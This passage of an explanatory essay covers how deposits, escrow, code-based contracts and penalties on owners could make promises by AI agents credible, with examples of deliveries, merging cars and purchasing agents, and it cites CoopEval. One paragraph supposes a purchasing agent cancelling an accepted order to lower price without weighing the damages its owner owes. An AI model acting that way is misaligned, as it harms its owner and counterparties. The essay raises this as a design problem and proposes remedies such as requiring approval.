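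A deposit of more than €200 would make the roaster's promise credible, as long as someone can check whether it delivered the coffee. Weight and delivery time are easy to check, but quality may not be, and private facts, such as how urgently a car needs a gap, are even harder to verify. As with fines for cars, the penalty must be larger if checks are sometimes wrong. If the escrow service in the first example caught a slacker only half the time and wrongly penalized a hard worker 10% of the time, each deposit would have to be larger than 2.5 points (1 ÷ (0.5 − 0.1)), and honest players would sometimes lose theirs.

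A lawsuit can also take months, while two cars at a merge have seconds. A slow penalty can't undo a crash, but it can still deter, because the agent's owner knows about it beforehand, and one framework agreement could cover thousands of later exchanges. For purchases, a program could hold the money and release it as soon as a scanner records the delivery, though it would also pay immediately if the scanner were wrong. The Model Law recognizes contracts written in code and terms that depend on changing data.

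An agent owns nothing, so any penalty has to reach its owner. That works well with an established retailer but badly with a company that has €500 in the bank, because a €10,000 fine deters it no more than a €500 fine. Taking a deposit first solves this problem but ties up the owner's money in the meantime. An owner whose agents are negotiating 1,000 deals at once, with a €100 deposit on each, needs €100,000.

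The penalty must also influence what the agent does. In CoopEval, each model's own score included the contract payments. A purchasing agent told to find the lowest price might cancel an order without considering the damages its owner will owe. The owner could instruct the agent to count those damages, or use ordinary code to stop it from cancelling an accepted order without approval. Another company usually can't check whether the owner has done either, but it can check whether the owner stands to lose enough to make either worthwhile.
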